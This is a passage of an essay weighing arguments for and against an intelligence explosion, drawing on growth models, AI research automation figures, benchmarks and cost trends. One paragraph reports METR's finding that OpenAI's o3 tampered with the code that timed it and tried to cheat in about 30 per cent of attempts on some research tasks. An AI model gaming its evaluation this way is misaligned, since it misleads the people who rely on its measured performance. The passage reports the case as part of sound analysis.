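A single slow step can also limit how fast a whole process becomes. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Improving AI involves mining materials, building factories and generating power as well as thinking, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient at once. His fourth reason is that growth eventually meets physical limits, and the transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These two reasons show that growth must slow at some point,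 but not whether that will happen before or after machines reach AI++.

The last reason is that exponential increases in computation have produced only linear gains in performance. Thorstad cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a factor of 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

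What linear gains show about diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure them. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, whatever their ratings. A steady rise in rating therefore means that this ratio grows exponentially against a fixed opponent. Chalmers had conceded that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on the logarithm of that measure, so he required a measure that fits our intuitive idea of intelligence. Thorstad is right that proponents haven't supplied one, but without it, linear gains on existing scales don't refute the proportionality thesis either.

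### Turing's computer and Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He wrote that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet it seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

Thorstad finds several faults with this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were available, so it is weak evidence about much later improvements. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could base his argument on design ability alone, but then the machines Turing designed would need some design ability, and it isn't obvious that they had any. It also isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and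 an average person was small. These are good criticisms, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

Bostrom made a different argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed that

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumed that once an AI system designs its own improvements, optimization power will be proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to I. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows hyperbolically, at a rate proportional to I².

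Bostrom supports the second possibility with a historical argument. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and better software, then recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence (1/I). Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, since research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the number of transistors.

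The rise in research effort is weaker evidence against Bostrom than it seems. At a rate of one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings in the number of transistors. Although each doubling in transistors took more effort than the last, each additional transistor took far less, and Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit. Thorstad's case against him therefore rests mainly on the claim that transistors are a poor measure of intelligence.

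### More researchers, harder ideas

Progress need not slow when research productivity falls, as long as the amount of research rises fast enough. AI could make it rise very fast, because anyone who has one AI researcher can run as many copies as their computers allow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a simple form,

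growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same level of ability. R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

If humans do all the research and their number stays the same, growth slows down as A rises, for any β above zero. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in step with A, and

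growth rate of A = A^(λ − β).

The ratio λ/β, or r, is the return to research effort, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Growth speeds up if r is greater than one and slows down if it is less than one. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Return to research effort (r) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
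|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | About 25 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 1,000 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, so Thorstad's fishing argument does not show which row is right. In the semiconductor example, research productivity fell steadily even though r was about five.

When r is 2, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 3.4 years, so one of the assumptions must fail before then. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the time between AI generations. This would rule out the most extreme explosions but not Chalmers's conclusion. If each of his 49 generations took a year, AI++ would still arrive within decades of AI+.

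The model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Copies of one researcher may share the same blind spots, and they need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If there were many more AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, many of them might have to wait for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computation, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive.

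### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet would reject the idea that more machine intelligence means proportionately more research. In a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, a culture and tools as well as a brain. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve proportionately more. In his view, no individual human can build an AI more intelligent than a human, because that takes a whole civilisation, and he thought an individual AI would be no more able to build one more intelligent than itself.

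He also pointed out that self-improving systems are already common. Better robots help manufacture better robots, and scientific knowledge helps scientists discover more. But he argued that these systems improve at a steady or slowing rate because other parts become bottlenecks. He described modern scientific progress as linear.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He argued that human brains are all about the same size and have the same basic design, so differences between people are poor evidence about what a much larger or faster mind could do. Humans can build rockets, which even the most intelligent chimpanzees cannot. He also argued that a single system can sometimes outdo a civilisation. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game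 Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything human players had learned about the game.

He considered bottlenecks by imagining AI researchers' minds running 1,000 times faster, but without new experiments in physics or biology. He thought AI progress might speed up by only a factor of 50, but that this would still be a very large change. He added that the world economy has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck so far.

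Yudkowsky is right that the range of human ability sets no limit on machines. AlphaGo Zero is less persuasive as a model for AI research, because a Go program can play games quickly and the winner is always clear, whereas an AI experiment may take weeks and have an ambiguous result. Yudkowsky also broadly agreed that scientific progress had recently been linear, but blamed bureaucracy. That explanation doesn't fit the semiconductor figures well, since chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to do research efficiently and their productivity still fell. Chollet's bottlenecks are therefore a serious possibility, but how much they slow research has to be measured.

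### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computation for training. In their model this happens if three numbers multiply to more than one:

- the return to research effort, r
- the proportionate increase in research effort from a one-point rise in AI capabilities
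- the rise in capabilities, in points, from a given proportionate increase in algorithmic efficiency.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For the last number they use 6.5, meaning that the index rises by 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. To estimate r, they compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they put r at about 1. Each extra point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The feedback therefore has about 60 per cent of the strength it would need.

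This result depends heavily on the estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The table shows what each implies if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

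The lowest estimate covers only the main stage of training, while the two highest cover the whole process of developing a model. If the tenfold estimate is right, 9 per cent would already be more than enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, but efficiency has not, then r is lower and the threshold is higher.

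Cunningham and colleagues add that the 9 per cent figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them described the calculation as very loose and meant as a first draft in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems. They had considered many reasons why an acceleration might not last and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

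One of those reasons is that AI may improve only some of the algorithms that developers need. Suppose that the cost of training a model is the sum of the costs of two processes, and that AI can make only one of them cheaper. Progress will speed up at first, then stall when the other process accounts for nearly all the cost. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at 50 per cent of the highest possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

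AI might also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can easily check the results, without improving as much at other work. The result would be a superhuman AI engineer but not AI++ (superintelligence). This is one of Chalmers's correlation obstacles.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model in which growing difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying progress. Progress in this model can also be rapid without self-amplification, so the speed of recent progress does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion has begun. But if organisations share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation is.

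### Measurements of AI doing AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. It adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without human help, and that reaching that point is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Workers estimate smaller productivity gains, of 1.4 to 2 times in one survey of technical workers and about 4 times in an Anthropic document. Lines of code are therefore a poor measure of progress, though all of these figures point to a large effect.

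In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the bottlenecks Thorstad describes would limit the speed-up to about 35 per cent. At 90 per cent, research would go ten times faster. The real gain may be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but most of the possible speed-up comes from automating the last part of the work.

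OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, better coding has not yet led to better research overall, as one would expect if something other than coding is the bottleneck.

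A small independent study suggests that the bottleneck might be judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and newer systems may do better. But if AI agents lack good judgement, running more copies of them will not help much until they acquire it.

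### Slower or never

If the return to research effort, r, were below one, growth would slow but not stop. In the simple model, lowering r from 1 to 0.8 increases the time for a thousandfold gain in efficiency from 10 years to about 25. This would rule out an explosion within months, but 25 years is still within the decades that Chalmers allows. However, a thousandfold gain in efficiency is not a thousandfold gain in intelligence, and nobody knows how much efficiency AI++ would require.

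If r were 0.5, the same gain would take about 1,000 years, much longer than Chalmers allows. But that calculation assumes nobody adds more chips or human researchers. Semiconductor companies kept adding resources for four decades, and AI companies could do the same. Harder problems would then make superintelligence more expensive, and its arrival would depend on how long people were willing and able to pay.

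Diminishing returns would prevent superintelligence altogether only if returns ran out completely before AI++, as they do in Chalmers's example where each gain is half the previous one. None of the objectors has shown that this will happen. Thorstad says explicitly that his reasons do not make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. Even McDermott, who saw little reason to think AI++ possible, agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible.

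Chalmers argues that even a ceiling just above human level would matter less than one might expect. Large numbers of AI+ systems running on very fast hardware might achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks the combined system would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, though he does not claim that it would be AI++.

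## Whether present methods will stall

Some critics think the method AI companies now use will stop improving before it reaches human level. This is a narrower claim than saying superintelligence is too hard to build, because people can look for another method if this one fails. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers large language models a dead end. But according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he left Meta to build a different kind of system at his own company, AMI Labs. He would have little reason to do that if he thought no method could work.

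A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Since late 2024, the training that follows, called post-training, has relied heavily on a form of reinforcement learning (RL) in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

### What critics say is missing

One complaint is that language models, unlike new employees, mostly don't get better at a job by doing it. A model can consult saved notes and the current conversation, but its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed afterwards. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, gave this as one of his reasons for putting AGI about a decade away.

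Karpathy also stressed reliability, and expected each further "nine", from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent, to take about as much work as the one before. Reliability matters most on long tasks, where errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish a 50-step job without an error about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step it will succeed 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it will succeed 95 per cent of the time. Karpathy gave the interview before any of the 2026 systems discussed below came out, so it is weak evidence of what he would say about them.

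The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on problems resembling their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. He published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. In September 2026, according to *AGI has arrived* in Expansión, he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

LeCun mainly objects that language models lack a model of the physical world, an internal picture of how things behave that would let a system predict the effects of its actions. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* sets out his calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes per token, that comes to somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic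 nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in a little over 100 terabytes through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that text provides too little information for human-level intelligence.

The calculation shows how little of human experience is in text, but it proves less than LeCun wants. Much of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before. People who are born blind grow up with normal intelligence, so not all of that visual data can be necessary for it. Developers also already train many models on images and video as well as text. But Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) that LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

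Many other researchers had similar doubts in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that existing systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, lack the memory for particular events that people have, and have gaps in their grasp of cause and effect and of physical reality. A survey of 475 people accompanied the report. In the result that newspapers repeated most often, given in TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

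The survey asked about scaling existing approaches, so someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI within five years could have answered "very unlikely". Respondents answered by early 2025, only a few months after developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable problems. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believed then, but it can't show whether they still believe it.

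### The wall of 2024

Some of critics' past predictions of a stall are now old enough to check. In November 2024, The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been one of the strongest believers in scale, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (*OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations*).

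These reports were largely right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it was a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, also says that the growth of pretraining has stalled.

But AI did not stop improving. In September 2024, two months before the reports, OpenAI had announced o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than it did before. The best score rose from about 142 with o1 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Gains from pretraining alone were probably slowing when the 2024 reports appeared, but it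 was wrong to conclude from them that AI progress as a whole was slowing.

### Puzzles that are easy for people

François Chollet, whose doubts about an intelligence explosion appear above, designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI. They are relevant to Marcus's complaint because they measure how well a system copes with problems it has not seen before. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

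The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, but according to *Announcing ARC-AGI-2 and ARC Prize 2025*, plain language models scored zero and reasoning models in single digits. In February 2026, Google announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that its system had scored 84.6 per cent, a result ARC Prize verified.

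ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, instead has AI systems play small games without instructions. A system must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Humans can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at launch scored 0.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent.

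In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage which information the model has available during a long game. The Next Web attributed the higher score to the harness in an article titled *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026).

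The lower score is the fair comparison with Claude Opus 5, but the higher one counts when asking whether engineers can build a system that learns unfamiliar games, because the harness is part of that system. Every system had once scored close to zero on this test, but by either score it was evidence of a barrier for only about six months.

A critic could answer that developers work hard on whatever test is in the news, so each success shows only that they can fix one weakness at a time. This objection has some merit. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI, and a small game is much simpler than an office. The results still count against a strong version of Marcus's view, that neural networks cannot handle new rules at all.

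### Problems that are hard for people

In November 2024 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest and expected that AI would not solve them for "several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, and the best system solved about 5 per cent of them.

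In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The new version of Tier 4, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has 43 problems, and in September GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of them, a score of 97.6 per cent. It then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

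The scores from 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable, because some of the early failures may have been correct answers to faulty problems. OpenAI also paid for the original problems and had access to many of them. But Epoch AI withheld some, and a system that misses only one problem in 43 must also have done well on problems its developer hadn't seen. Tao's "several years" turned out to be less than two, even for problems harder than those he was discussing.

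### What the scores leave open

These tests have short problems with definite answers. METR, the evaluation organisation, tries to measure something closer to real work. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the system's 50 per cent time horizon.

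GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023, GPT-5 about three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Many forecasts of superintelligence within a few years extend this trend.

A system that fails half the time is of limited use, however, and horizons shrink quickly as the required reliability rises. In METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes but the 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Ord has proposed a simple model in which a system runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a forum discussion, he applies it to a system that completes 70-minute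 tasks half the time, and finds that it could manage only one-minute tasks at 99 per cent reliability. But he credits Gus Hamilton with showing that the risk falls as a task goes on, and Hamilton's estimates of 99 per cent horizons differ from METR's by a factor of 20. Nobody really knows how long a task today's systems can do with the reliability people expect of a good colleague.

The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Once a system reaches the limit of what a test can measure, the test can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

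Cheating is another problem. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, tampered with the code that timed it. The model tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. METR counts detected cheating as failure, so its scores are too high if it misses some cases, but may be too low if the model could have solved the task honestly. In June 2026 METR said that its time-horizon figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

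The strongest challenge to the trend in time horizons comes from AI companies' published figures on their own use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real work tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the leading systems' benchmark scores are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Naam adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts.

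Part of the gap comes from how human completion times are measured. METR times programmers who are generally skilled but new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of a factor of three or four. Lee points out that real tasks also depend on other people and on changing goals, and automatically marked benchmarks capture little of this. This is good evidence for Karpathy's concern about reliability. It counts against forecasts of fully automated AI research within a year or so, but if the nine-minute horizon keeps growing, present methods have not stalled.

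Results on open-ended research are weaker too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took them about 16 hours, worth $2,500 at an assumed wage. METR gave each AI model up to $10,000 to improve on an already excellent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no verified gains, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The best model was more cost-effective than people on budgets up to about $3,300, but less so above that. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI ideas were usable but that many were not very original.

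### Ord's argument from cost

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) presents Ord's more general reason to expect a slowdown. Language models improve steadily as developers add computation, but each equal improvement requires multiplying the computation used so far. In OpenAI's original measurements of pretraining, halving the model's error took about a million times more computation. Computer scientists usually take such a pattern to mean that a problem is intractable, or at least that it is for the approach in use.

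He then applied the same reasoning to the methods that took over from pretraining. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, read the slopes off charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. On a mathematics contest for strong school students, a model could rise from 20 to 80 per cent if it used about 100 times more computation to answer each question. To get the same rise from reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have needed about 10,000 times more RL training. Suppose that an answer costs ten cents at the start:

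| Score | By thinking longer: cost per answer | By more RL: training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.10 | 1 unit |
| 50% | $1 | 100 units |
| 80% | $10 | 10,000 units |

Reinforcement learning (RL) looked cheap at first because developers had done so little of it. If a model's pretraining cost $100 million and its RL cost $1 million, ten times more RL raises the total only from $101 million to $110 million. Another tenfold increase brings the total to $200 million, and the next brings it to $1.1 billion. From then on, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies nearly the whole bill by ten. Ord thought in late 2025 that the leading companies were close to this point. That would leave longer thinking as the main way to turn more computation into better results, and users pay for that with every question.

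In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord found some signs of this in METR's data by dividing the cost of an AI's attempt at a task by the hours a person would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. The o3 model cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage. If this trend continues, AI systems will be able to do long tasks some time before anyone can afford to use them for those tasks. Ord warned that the data covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models may have been several times too high.

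Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but replies that costs fall over time. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and buy better chips. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, so a task that cost $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

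Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, because it rests on a few points from charts whose axes mostly lack numbers and because better training methods can make the line steeper. In one experiment, an improved form of reinforcement learning (RL) gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as a common older form, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Ord argues that better pretraining algorithms have only reduced the computation needed at every point on the curve by the same factor, so each further improvement still requires multiplying computation by as much as before. If researchers can also make the curve for RL steeper, his pessimism about RL is premature.

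*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers another reply. A longer task takes more computation, just as it takes a person more hours, so AI becomes less competitive only if its cost grows faster than the human's. The post suggests that this mostly did not happen during 2025. Ord's hourly figures suggest that it did, but he has doubts about the prices, so the figures don't settle the question.

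Even if Ord is right about the slope, falling prices limit what follows from it. Suppose a new ability needs 100 times more computation per answer than users can afford. If costs fall tenfold a year, it becomes affordable in two years, and if they fall fivefold, in just under three. Epoch AI admits that the decline may slow and that small imitations of large models tend to be brittle. But Ord's argument would rule out the ability ever becoming affordable only if costs stopped falling altogether.

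Ord expects the boost that AI has received from growing computation since 2020 to fall by about half, and he predicted in the same forum discussion "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He allows that new ways of using computation may keep arriving in time to sustain progress, as new techniques did for computer chips under Moore's law.

### Signs of a slowdown in late 2026

There was little sign of a slowdown by the end of 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying its internal data and interviewing researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was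 not the cause, and thought most of the acceleration came from AI's help with research.

METR also looked for obstacles in algorithms, computation or data that might stop progress over the following 12 months, and saw no evidence of serious ones. This would be the best available evidence against a stall if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the project and has no confidence in its conclusion about them.

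The acceleration is also uncertain. METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3, and noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, on which reinforcement learning works best. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Part of Anthropic's speed may therefore have come from catching up with its rivals. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the acceleration is real but says that it is clear only when one counts Anthropic's unreleased models.

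Two weeks later, METR published an assessment of publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. This evidence makes it hard to argue that present methods had already stalled, but it doesn't refute Ord, who did not expect much slowing before 2027.

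### How long a stall would last

If the critics are right and language models level off below human ability, that wouldn't refute Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI within centuries, because the premise doesn't depend on a particular method. Superintelligence would be delayed until researchers found a better method, and past cases suggest very different estimates of how long that would take.

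When progress from pretraining slowed in 2024, there was no wait for a new method, since OpenAI had announced o1 before newspapers reported the slowdown. An earlier problem with neural networks took much longer to overcome. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that the simplest networks could not learn certain elementary patterns. Networks with more layers could, but a practical way to train them became widely known only in 1986. They did not outperform other methods of recognising images until 2012, 43 years after the problem became clear, partly because computers had been too slow.

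If present methods stall and researchers have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding one that works, the average wait is five years. If the chance is 2 per cent, the average wait is 50 years, and there is a 13 per cent chance that it lasts more than a century. A five-year wait would prove a forecast for 2030 wrong, and a 50-year wait would do the same to nearly every forecast that AI companies now make, but both are compatible with Chalmers's forecast. To conclude that superintelligence will never arrive, a critic would have to argue that every other method people could find will stall too, and the failure of language models would be only slight evidence for that.

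Some of the shortcomings that critics name may also take longer to fix than others. Reliability has been improving with present methods, though more slowly than benchmark scores suggest, so it may not need a new idea. Learning on the job and understanding the physical world may need one, and the tests that AI systems have recently mastered measure little of either. LeCun's company and others are already working on alternatives, but that work would slow if investors responded to a stall by withdrawing their money.

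A stall could also end abruptly. Ord points out that people learn from far less data than language models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. Once somebody found one, developers could run it simultaneously on all the data centres already built for language models.

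## What a loss of funding would do to AI progress

"The money will run out" could mean that AI companies will raise their spending more slowly, hold it steady, or cut it by half or by nine-tenths. To estimate the effect of each, we first need to explain how spending makes AI more capable.

### From money to capability

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), sets out the usual account. Investment adds to the stock of effective compute, effective compute determines how much work AI can automate, and the resulting economic growth pays for more investment. The amount of computation depends in turn on how much developers spend and how much each dollar buys, and better algorithms multiply its effect, so

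growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency.

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49-fold. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, close to most of the estimates given earlier, effective compute grows about 15.6-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49 × 3). At that rate, it increases a thousandfold in about 2.5 years (log 1,000 / log 15.6). The table shows how this changes as funding tightens.

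| Spending on computation | Yearly growth in spending | In computation per dollar | In algorithms | In effective compute | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows at the recent rate | 3.5 | 1.49 | 3 | 15.6 | 2.5 years |
| Grows by half each year | 1.5 | 1.49 | 3 | 6.7 | 3.6 years |
| Stops growing | 1 | 1.49 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.6 years |
| Stops growing, and algorithms slow down | 1 | 1.49 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 8.6 years |
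| Falls by 90% at once, then stays flat, and algorithms slow down | 1 after the fall | 1.49 | 1.5 | 2.2 after the fall | 11.5 years |

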